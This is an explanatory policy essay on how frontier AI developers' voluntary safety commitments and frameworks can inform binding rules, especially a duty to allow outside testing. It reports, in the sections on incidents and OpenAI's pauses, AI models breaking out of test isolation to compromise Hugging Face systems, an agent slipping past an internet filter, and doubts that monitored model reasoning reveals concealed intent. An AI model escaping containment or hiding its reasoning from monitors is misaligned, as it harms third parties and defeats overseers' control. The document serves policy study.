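# How voluntary developer commitments can inform the drafting of binding AI rules

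## What developers have promised and why lawmakers read it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, analyse data and carry out long tasks. In 2023 these companies began to publish promises about how they would test, secure and release their models, at a time when hardly any law required them to. Lawmakers in California, New York, Brussels and elsewhere have since written rules on the same subjects, and many of those rules closely resemble the promises. Whoever drafts the next rule will have many company documents to consult and must work out what they are evidence of.

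In the pledges that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, "frontier" covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category as better ones appear. Legislators have preferred a measurable threshold, usually the amount of computation used in training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary texts up to June 2026, lists that threshold as 10^26 operations in the Californian and New York laws and 10^25 for the heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act.

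### Pledges, frameworks and system cards

A pledge to a government is the shortest and most general of the documents. Many companies sign the same text, usually after talks with the officials who will announce it, so the wording has to suit all of them.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In most of them, the developer names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and describes the level of ability at which a model would pose it. The developer promises to test for that ability and says which safeguards it will add if a model has it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments". For example, under version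 2 of OpenAI's framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes at length, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, the safeguards must be in place even during development.

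A developer publishes a system card (some companies call it a "model card") when it releases a particular model. The card describes how the developer trained the model, which tests it ran before release, what those tests showed and the model's known limitations. A framework, by contrast, is a standing policy that covers many models over several years.

The difference between pledges, frameworks and system cards matters when a drafter looks for something specific, such as testing by outsiders. In a pledge, the company promises that outside testing will happen. Its framework may add when the testers come in and what the company will do about their findings. The company reports what testers did with an actual model only in the system card, and even there it is describing its own conduct.

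### The promises, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced pledges from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text of the pledges, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight commitments. The first is to internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model or try to make it behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. The companies promised to build a testing regime that would use independent experts for all major public releases within the scope of the pledge. Other commitments cover protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), sharing information about risks, and publishing reports on each significant new model. Where the text mentions particular models, it applies only to ones more powerful overall than any then on the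 market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading products of that summer.

The White House and the companies both presented the pledges as a stage on the way to law. The White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. But Ee and O'Brien, writing at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the pledges might turn out to be either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. They also noted that the companies had promised to run tests but had not said how the results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would see the final version rather than an earlier one.

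Eight more companies made commitments in a second round on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A week later, Anthropic published the first safety framework, drawing on an idea from the evaluation group now called METR. The policy sorts models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and each level brings stricter requirements. It partly filled the gap that Ee and O'Brien had noticed. At least on paper, a bad red-teaming result now had a consequence. Anthropic (2023) explained in its announcement that, at the third level, it would not deploy a model that showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse when expert red-teamers attacked it, and contrasted this with a commitment only to perform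 red-teaming.

Anthropic also hoped that policymakers would take inspiration from the document. That November, its chief executive went further and called such policies "a prototype" for regulation, not a substitute for it (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He wanted governments to build testing and auditing regimes from the best elements of several companies' policies, rather than copy Anthropic's text into law, since that text was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect.

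The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 turned one company's experiment into a common promise. Sixteen organisations signed at first, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. The archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) obliges each of them, in honour if not in law, to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The core of the promise runs as follows:

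- The signatory assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explains how it chose them.
- It describes the safeguards that will keep risks within those thresholds, and the process it will follow if a model reaches one.
- In the extreme case it will not "develop or deploy a model or system at all", if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

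The last of these promises is the strongest in any of the government pledges. How much it forbids depends on the second, which lets each company set its own thresholds. Governments may contribute to those thresholds "as appropriate", and signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons. Two companies could therefore both fully keep the promise, yet one could release a much more dangerous model than the other.

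Four more organisations joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also covers twelve developers. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, as having no framework. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

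*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) set out in September 2026 to collect every public version of every framework and still found only twelve developers that had published one. That July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, was still urging Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework.

The contents of developers' policies have changed a great deal. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. A drafter who cites the industry's frameworks without a date could be citing a promise that has since been dropped.

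A framework that a developer first published voluntarily may now fulfill a legal duty. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must also maintain one.

### Where a promise can land in law

Company promises can enter law through several kinds of text, which differ in who writes them and how hard they are to change. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as California's SB 53. A regulation, in American and British usage, is a rule that an agency or minister makes under powers granted by a statute. It is equally binding but usually quicker to amend. (The EU's AI Act is formally a "regulation", but the EU's legislature passed it and it functions as a statute.) A technical standard is a detailed specification that experts agree on in a standards body, and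 it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A code of practice lists measures through which a company can show that it complies with a duty the legislature has stated only broadly. The EU chose a code of practice for frontier models. According to CSIS, the AI Act sets out four broadly worded duties for their developers, and the detail is in a code that companies may sign.

### Why drafters start from company documents

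The most obvious reason lawmakers read developers' commitments is that developers know the most about the subject. Only a handful of firms have the computing resources and expertise to build frontier models, and few people elsewhere have watched one go from training to release. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks, and about which safeguards work. For many questions a drafter must settle, such as how long a test takes or what access a tester needs, a published company document may be the only detailed account available.

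Drafters also have little else to copy. Bengio and colleagues describe the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations now use for general-purpose AI. Aviation and nuclear power have older and stricter methods, with explicit numerical limits on risk. AI developers have typically not set such limits, and a drafter who wanted to apply those methods to AI would have to invent much of the procedure.

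Lawmakers also have a political reason to read these commitments. In the American states that CSIS studied, the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed the much lighter SB 53. This is a good reason to expect that a rule close to existing practice will pass, but no reason to think it is strict enough.

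The companies' greater knowledge is also the main reason for caution, because they wrote these documents about themselves and have a large interest in what the law ends up requiring. CSIS also found that largely the same companies, experts and civil society groups had advised lawmakers in each jurisdiction. Where the laws resemble one another and the frameworks, that agreement therefore counts for less than if each legislature had reached it independently. No one has shown that the frameworks work, either. There are still few outside checks on whether developers comply with them, and Bengio and colleagues call the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

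### A duty to let outsiders test

Suppose a legislator asks a drafter for a clause requiring frontier developers to let outside experts test a model before its release. The experts might come from a specialist firm, a university or a government institute, as long as the developer does not employ them.

Drafters of a rule on outside evaluation can build on existing commitments. Companies promised external red-teaming in 2023 and again at Seoul. In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before public release. But the Seoul wording leaves companies discretion. Signatories are to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all" external actors take part in assessing risk. Legislators also disagree about whether to require outside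 evaluation. According to CSIS, lawmakers in California and New York added this requirement to their bills and then removed it, while those in Illinois approved a bill that keeps it.

So the clause has a good many blanks. Somebody has to decide who qualifies as a tester, which version of the model they receive and for how long, whether they may test it with its safeguards switched off, who reads their report, and whether a bad result stops the release. The drafter's work on them falls into seven steps:

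1. Decide what an industry practice can prove. If five developers admit outside testers, then outside testing is possible; whether the law should demand it from everyone is a separate question.
2. Read the pledges, frameworks and system cards closely enough to tell a firm promise from a hedged one, and judge which of them can serve as precedent, meaning here an existing practice offered as a reason for a rule.
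3. Check whether the developers that promised outside testing carried it out.
4. Work out what remains unknown when nobody independent has seen the evidence behind a published claim.
5. Set the level of the duty, which could follow what most developers already do, what the most careful one does, or something stricter than either.
6. Choose among statute, regulation, standard and code, and write the words.
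7. Consider how developers will behave once they see that a promise can become an obligation, since the next framework may promise less.

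## Deciding what an industry practice can prove

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that an outside laboratory spent two weeks testing a model before its release. A drafter could cite that statement to support a claim that outside testing happens, that developers can arrange it, that they can afford it, or that it makes a model safe enough to release. The statement is fair evidence that the testing happened but almost no evidence that it was enough.

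### Four claims about one practice

A drafter can cite an industry practice descriptively, to show what developers do or can do, or prescriptively, to show what the law ought to require. Claims that a practice exists, is feasible or is affordable are descriptive, because an investigator with enough access could settle them by finding out what happened, who could repeat it and what it cost. Affordability involves some judgement, since people disagree about how large a burden is reasonable, but whether a firm could pay and stay in business is a question of fact. The claim that a safeguard is sufficient is prescriptive, because someone must first decide how much risk the public should accept, and information about company behaviour cannot settle that.

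| Claim | Applied to outside testing | Use | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | A developer let outsiders test a model before release | Descriptive | Confirmation from the testers |
| It is feasible | Other developers could arrange the same thing | Descriptive | Details of access, time and staff, from more than one company |
| It is affordable | Developers could bear the cost and the delay | Descriptive | Cost data |
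| It is enough | Models that pass would be safe enough to release | Prescriptive | Incident records, expert judgement and a decision about acceptable risk |

Descriptive claims are very useful in a legislative hearing. If a lobbyist objects that no developer could give outsiders access to an unreleased model, one well-documented case of a developer doing so is enough to refute the objection.

Cost data is harder to find, and a drafter has to read it carefully. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring models takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference is the running of a trained model). The figure is useful, but it is a share of the monitored compute, not of OpenAI's total compute. OpenAI also mentions "great cost and delays" from tighter security but gives no figures for them.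 For a duty of outside testing, the drafter would want the testers' fees, the hours the developer's staff spent helping them, and the number of days testing added to the release schedule.

One serious incident can show that a safeguard was not enough, but a clean record is much weaker evidence that a safeguard is sufficient, because the worst harms are rare and a weak safeguard may not have been tested yet. During internal tests of hacking ability in 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the environment meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* concedes that the models did so "despite existing controls". OpenAI could evidently build and afford those controls, but they were not sufficient to prevent the incident.

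The count of incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. If its incident count rises after that, the cause could be more failures or just better reporting.

When there are few incidents to learn from, a drafter can ask experts. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible.

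These figures are encouraging for the outside-testing clause, but they have limits. The survey measured what experts expect, since hardly anyone has data on how well the audits work. It asked them to make the strong assumptions that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator was watching. Only 7.9% of the respondents, or six people, came from industry, so the feasibility result barely reflects the views of the people who would have to arrange the access. The respondents also endorsed a fairly strong audit, in which testers could fine-tune the model (train it further to see what it could be made to do), so a drafter can't cite the 87% in support of a clause that gives testers a week with the finished product.

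### The case for treating practice as the standard

Many people nonetheless want to go straight from what good companies do to what the law should demand. The argument is better than it may sound:

1. Developers know their own systems better than anyone else does.
2. Their published practice reflects that knowledge.
3. Practice that reflects the best available knowledge is a fair legal standard.
4. So the developers' published practice is a fair legal standard.

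Developers mostly do know their systems best. In early August 2026, only OpenAI could have noticed that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. But managing a dangerous technology takes more than knowledge of the model, and engineers in other industries have been doing it for much longer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that emerging safety practices for frontier models are often misaligned with established risk management and may even undermine it. It also found no stable scientific consensus to draw on. Legislators know even less than developers, which is a fair reason to rely on developers for questions such as how long a test takes. But developers have no special expertise in how much risk a city's hospitals or power grid should bear.

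The claim that published practice reflects this knowledge is weaker, because commercial pressure and secrecy both create gaps between what a company knows and what it publishes. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes commercial pressure as a prisoner's dilemma. All developers might be better off if everyone took more care, but each can gain by moving faster than the rest. A company might know that a thorough test takes six weeks and still publish a policy that allows only two, because its rivals will not wait.

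Outsiders often learn how a safeguard worked only when the company changes it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools.

Wildeford thinks public promises put a company's reputation at stake, so backsliding can bring public outrage and government action if somebody is paying attention. Secrecy can also hide good work, and a company's actual testing may be more careful than its published account. But in that case published practice is still a poor guide to what the company knows, and it is all the drafter has.

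Even if every developer published everything it knew, the standard could still be wrong, because much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of outside testing would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm, $4 million of it to the developer and $26 million to everyone else. The extra month would leave society $20 million better off but the developer $6 million worse off, so a perfectly informed and perfectly honest developer, looking after its shareholders, would skip it. Hugging Face experienced this problem on a small scale when it suffered the effects of another company's experiment.

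Liability is the usual answer to this gap, but it only helps if courts judge a developer by something other than what developers normally do. If injured people can sue, the developer has to take the $26 million into account too. But if following the custom were a complete defence, a company that tested as briefly as its rivals would pay nothing, and liability would give none of them a reason to test for longer.

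A defender could also argue that holding a company to its own published words is fair, since the company can hardly complain of surprise. I think that is right, and it is a good argument for laws like SB 53 that make developers keep to their frameworks, but it has no bearing on whether those frameworks require enough.

### How negligence law treats custom

American courts have dealt with a version of this problem for more than a century. Under negligence law, someone who injures another person by failing to take reasonable care must pay for the damage. Defendants often say they did what everyone in their trade does, and judges have had to decide how far that excuses them.

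In *Texas and Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), a brakeman sued the railroad he worked for. On 7 February 1899, at Big Sandy, Texas, a conductor ordered Behymer, who had been in the job for about three months, onto the roofs of some freight cars to let off the brakes. Everyone involved knew the roofs were icy. The engine pulled the cars onto the main track and stopped suddenly. The jerk threw Behymer off balance, his trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars.

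The railroad wanted the jury to decide whether its crew had handled the train in the usual way. The trial court instead asked the jury whether the crew had used ordinary care, and the Supreme Court agreed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the standard, whether or not people usually meet it. He accepted that freight trains bump and jerk and that nobody can complain of this under ordinary circumstances. But when a man was known to be standing on ice, a jury could find that the crew had a duty to stop gently. The same reasoning would apply if a developer took a testing routine that was adequate for last year's models and used it unchanged on a model it knew to be more dangerous.

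While Behymer's case was about a custom that was too careless for the conditions, *The T.J. Hooper* was about a precaution that much of a trade had not taken at all. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on the 8th, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only shelter on that stretch of coast. By noon the next day they were in a gale off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow later sank.

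The government had been broadcasting weather forecasts from Arlington twice a day. Four other tugs with similar tows had set out at the same time, and all had put into the breakwater. The captains of the two unlucky tugs had their own radio receivers on board, but neither worked properly.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), held that custom gave the tugs' owner a duty to supply working radios. One captain had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried a set, and Coxe found the use of radio "so extensive as to amount almost to a universal practice". The appeal court upheld the result but found no general custom of owners supplying radios. In *The Tj Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) described the receivers on these two tugs as the captains' personal property and "partly a toy". He found that only one company supplied sets to its tugs, while the others relied on their crews.

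Hand held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that reasonable prudence is in most cases what people commonly do, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so the courts must in the end decide what care is required. He had good evidence that radios were practical and would have helped. One line already equipped its tugs with them, and a suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. The other captains had heard the forecasts and sheltered, and the *Montrose*'s captain admitted that he would have done the same had he heard them.

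Custom, then, is evidence of due care but is not conclusive, whether or not the defendant followed it. Hand considered the radios' price, reliability and benefit, and they did well on all three. He did not require every tug to carry whatever the most cautious owner carried. The evidence for outside testing of AI models is thinner. Some developers do it and most of the experts in the survey expect it to help, but the costs are largely unpublished, and nobody has a real-world comparison like the one between the tugs lost in the storm and the four that sheltered behind the breakwater.

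The disagreement between the two judges also shows that a finding of custom can depend on what is counted. From the same testimony about the same tugs, Coxe found a nearly universal practice because he counted radios on board, while Hand found no custom because he counted radios that owners supplied. The claim that "most frontier developers use outside testers" could similarly depend on who counts as an outside tester. The count might include a government institute that tests under its own agreement, a contractor whom the developer pays, and some academics who had access for a weekend.

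A legislature is freer than a court. Hand was deciding who should pay for two barges that had already sunk, and he could use only the facts of that voyage. Lawmakers can set a duty before anything goes wrong. They can require more than any company currently does, or tie the duty to the "state of the art", meaning the forefront of current knowledge and practice. Industry practice still matters to them, mostly because a voluntary commitment can affect later court cases. Wildeford points out that once a safety practice is common in an industry, even if not universal, an injured person's lawyer can use it to argue that a company without it was careless.

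### Are safety frameworks prototypes for law?

In November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive called safety frameworks "a prototype" for regulation. People who worried about catastrophic risk were already arguing over whether company frameworks were the right place to start, though both sides wanted binding rules eventually.

Supporters of safety frameworks, which were first called "responsible scaling policies" (RSPs), included METR, which came up with the idea, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by another supporter who had been helping to refine the idea, argues that even early policies such as Anthropic's reduce risk, because they create urgency around safeguards and make a pause more likely if the safeguards are late. It also says that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation. *RSPs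 are pauses done right*, by a researcher at Anthropic, goes a little further and calls good policies of this kind basically necessary as a first step. The researcher supported public campaigns for a pause in AI development but thought they lacked a coherent policy to ask for, whereas a scaling policy was a concrete proposal.

Wildeford gives the fullest account of how voluntary commitments are supposed to become law. Individual companies write policies, governments gather them into joint pledges, the workable parts become common practice, and legislators then codify that practice where companies ignore it or where it falls short. He says aviation rules developed this way, with airlines adopting technical standards through their trade associations before the government formalized them. Testing a practice first matters because a rule written without knowing how it will work can do harm. His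 example is the American law on environmental review, under which a full impact statement can take four or five years and delay the clean energy projects that environmentalists want.

The best-known criticism came from Siméon Campos, who posted *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* as simeon_c (2023). He called the policies a nice attempt at committing to specific practices, but argued that they lacked core parts of ordinary risk management, gave a rosy and misleading picture of the danger, and were designed in a way that let companies oversell while underdelivering. He expected the approach to do more harm than good by default.

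The complaint about risk management matters most to a drafter. In the established process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation decides early on what level of risk it will accept. An engineer might begin with the goal that no single failure should cause a death. The organisation then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is, compares the result with the level it chose, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. A typical safety framework starts partway through this process, with a worrying ability and the safeguards it would trigger, and often doesn't specify how much risk would remain. Campos objected to the word "responsible" in the name for the same reason. He thought nobody could rule out a 1% chance of extinction from models at the third of Anthropic's safety levels, so he proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

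More than two years after Campos's criticism, Ziosi and colleagues reached a similar view of company practice, though three of their 29 authors work at SaferAI, his own organisation, so the two are not wholly independent. Their paper also complicates his criticism, because most existing risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models and deal with narrower systems. A legislator who rejected the frameworks in 2023 would therefore not have had a finished alternative. Campos and others have since proposed one, adapted from nuclear power and aviation.

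The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because "prototype" has two meanings. It can mean a trial that shows whether a procedure works in practice, or a template whose contents the law should copy. The supporters have a strong case for treating frameworks as trials. Campos's objections mainly concern their use as templates, and even he thought much of the work behind the policies would be useful for filling in the details of a better system. For outside testing, a drafter could take the practical arrangements from the companies (when testers come in, what access they need, how to keep the model secure) but look elsewhere for the decision about how much risk a passing model may still carry.

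The remaining dispute is mostly about time. Wildeford himself worries that the path from voluntary practice to law suits technologies that change slowly and fail in small ways. Aviation had decades to make that transition, and dam builders could learn from a 1911 collapse that killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. If AI could cause a disaster too large to learn from, waiting for practice to mature is risky.

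Developers now make the prototype argument too. OpenAI urges governments to establish "consensus safeguards today" and strengthen them with experience. It also wants public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, which would support the drafter's clause. But if "consensus" means what all the leading developers will accept, the initial safeguards can be no stronger than the least willing developer will allow.

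### Two misreadings, and OpenAI's pauses

A drafter who confuses what companies do with what they should do tends to make one of two mistakes. The first is to treat a safeguard as sufficient because companies already have it, such as concluding that testing is a solved problem because developers already let outsiders test their models. The second is to assume that because no company does something, no company could. The tug owner in Hand's case had no working radios, even though they were cheap. A practice may be missing because it is too expensive or technically out of reach, but also because rivals don't do it, customers never asked for it, or nobody has published it.

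OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are a good test of both. Developers had already promised to stop under some conditions. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of company policies, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* called for safeguards during development at the Critical level. But if a legislator had proposed in early 2026 that developers must stop training when their safeguards fail, opponents could have answered that no company racing its competitors could realistically do so.

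On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller ones went ahead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but that neither was stopping.

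The second pause was wider than the first. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days.

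A leading developer can therefore pause, which answers the objection that pausing is impossible. The evidence that developers can afford to pause is weaker. OpenAI paused twice in about two months and kept competing. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman said the shift towards safety would be worth the cost to maintain confidence in American companies. Without figures, nobody can say what a pause would cost a smaller company, or one that had to pause at a time chosen by a regulator.

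The end of a pause is poor evidence that the danger has passed. The September escape came about a month after OpenAI had announced its hardened environments, so the August work had left at least one gap. The escape doesn't prove that the August pause was too short, since another two weeks of work might have missed the same flaw.

There were also doubts about the new monitoring, which relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited research showing that such reasoning does not always accurately reflect what the model is trying to do. OpenAI responded that it had designed its training to make that kind of concealment less likely.

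In September OpenAI set two conditions for restarting and then judged for itself whether it had met them. As the company stated them, neither required an outsider to agree. During the pause it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that frontier reinforcement learning runs should continue only with structured safety documentation. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making the argument as rigorous for AI would be hard. By its own account, then, it restarted without the kind of proof those industries would expect.

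A rule that requires developers to pause training after a serious incident would be better written around a condition, such as independent confirmation that the fault is fixed, than a fixed period. OpenAI took about two weeks over one repair and about 11 days over another, but a worse fault might need three months, so these cases don't justify a 14-day pause as industry practice. A duty to allow outside testing would also be better written around a condition. If past testers had two weeks with a model, that may only be the time left before its release.

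## Reading the documents and judging what counts as precedent

A drafter who wants to write "frontier developers already let outsiders test their models" in the notes to a bill has to cite particular passages, which vary a great deal. One company commits to an outside review while another only keeps the option of asking for one, and a quick reader can mistake both for support for the same rule. Reading every document slowly and in the same way catches most of these mistakes.

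### Coding a clause

To code a document is to break it into single actions and record the same facts about each, usually in a spreadsheet. If a company promises to test a model and publish the results, the sentence needs two rows, because the company could do one without the other. Each row has seven fields:

1. Who acts: the company, a named officer, an outside organisation, or the model itself.
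2. What they do, and to what. Testing a model is different from reading a report about it.
3. What triggers the action, and who decides that the trigger has occurred.
4. How strong the verb is. "Will" makes a promise, "aim to" states an intention, and "may" only keeps an option open.
5. What exceptions apply, including soft ones such as "where feasible".
6. Which version the words come from, and when it took effect.
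7. Whether the words report past conduct or promise future conduct.

Ideally, two people code the same document separately and compare their rows. Where they disagree, the clause is probably ambiguous, and it is better to learn that before copying the clause into a statute.

A clause is only as firm as its weakest field, so judging it by the verb alone, as most readers do, can mislead. A company that "will" do something whenever it thinks fit has promised hardly more than one that "may" do it. Another common mistake is to skip the second field and count every sentence that mentions an outsider.

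### Outside testing in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have clauses that a hurried drafter might cite as precedent for outside testing, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. The policy's main clause on outsiders concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks.

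Anthropic "will complete a full external review process" when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the officer who runs the policy, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the public version leaves out too much. The Trust, which is separate from Anthropic's management, can also request a review of any report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

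The reviewers see an almost unredacted report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic and are free to publish criticism of the report. The clause is strong, but it does not provide for testing before release. The reviewers receive a report instead of a model, and Anthropic does not publish these reports with each new release. It sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so a review could easily end after the decisions it concerns. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and calls the practice an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

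Only a weaker passage covers outsiders who evaluate the model itself. It says Risk Reports will cover evaluations done internally and "by external parties as appropriate". Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party review about once a year, but that reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures. The "who acts" field matters here too, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Claude is Anthropic's own model, not an outsider.

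OpenAI's clauses are more relevant to the drafter's subject. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, OpenAI says it "will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models", but only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". A similar clause covers outsiders who try to break the model's safeguards. In its own tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, which better shows what an attacker could extract. The clause on outside evaluators leaves unclear whether they get that version too.

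METR's chapter on accountability quotes a passage about sharing information from Google DeepMind's version 3.0. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities and "may also consider" telling other organisations. The clause does not provide for testing by anyone outside the company.

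| Clause | What outsiders do | Trigger | Verb | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, external review | Comment publicly on a Risk Report | "Highly capable" model plus heavy redaction, or the Trust's request | Will | Redactions for legal reasons |
| Anthropic 3.4, procedural review | Check that Anthropic followed its procedures | About once a year | Will | Does not cover outcomes |
| OpenAI 2, capabilities | Evaluate the model | OpenAI deems it warranted | Will | Only when available and feasible |
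| OpenAI 2, safeguards | Try to break the safeguards | OpenAI deems it warranted | Will | Only if high-quality testing is available |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, disclosure | Receive information | Google DeepMind finds an unmitigated, material risk | Aim to | Only where sharing helps safe development |

All five clauses are promises about future conduct, so none of them is evidence that an outsider has tested a model. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts are the versions METR quoted in December 2025, so a drafter would need to check for later ones before citing them.

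Comparing versions of a policy can show whether a promise has become weaker or stronger. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic said it "will solicit input from external experts" while assessing capabilities and safeguards. In version 3.4, it said it "will usually" seek feedback from trusted outsiders on its Risk Reports. "Will usually" is weaker than "will", but version 3.4 also adds public external review, so calling the whole change a retreat would be unfair.

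Some documents describe no existing practice. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reported on a draft code that Microsoft published in September for its own models. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if it can finish only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. Rule drafters could cite the code to show what Microsoft thinks a model should do. But most of its clauses describe the behavior of a model that Microsoft has yet to train, so the code is not evidence that any Microsoft model accepts shutdown, or that Microsoft knows how to build one that reliably does.

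### What METR found in twelve frameworks

METR has already done much of this reading. It compared the published policies of twelve developers, identified nine common elements, recorded which policies contained each one and quoted the relevant passages. The December 2025 edition of the comparison also includes matching text from the EU code of practice and SB 53 beside those passages.

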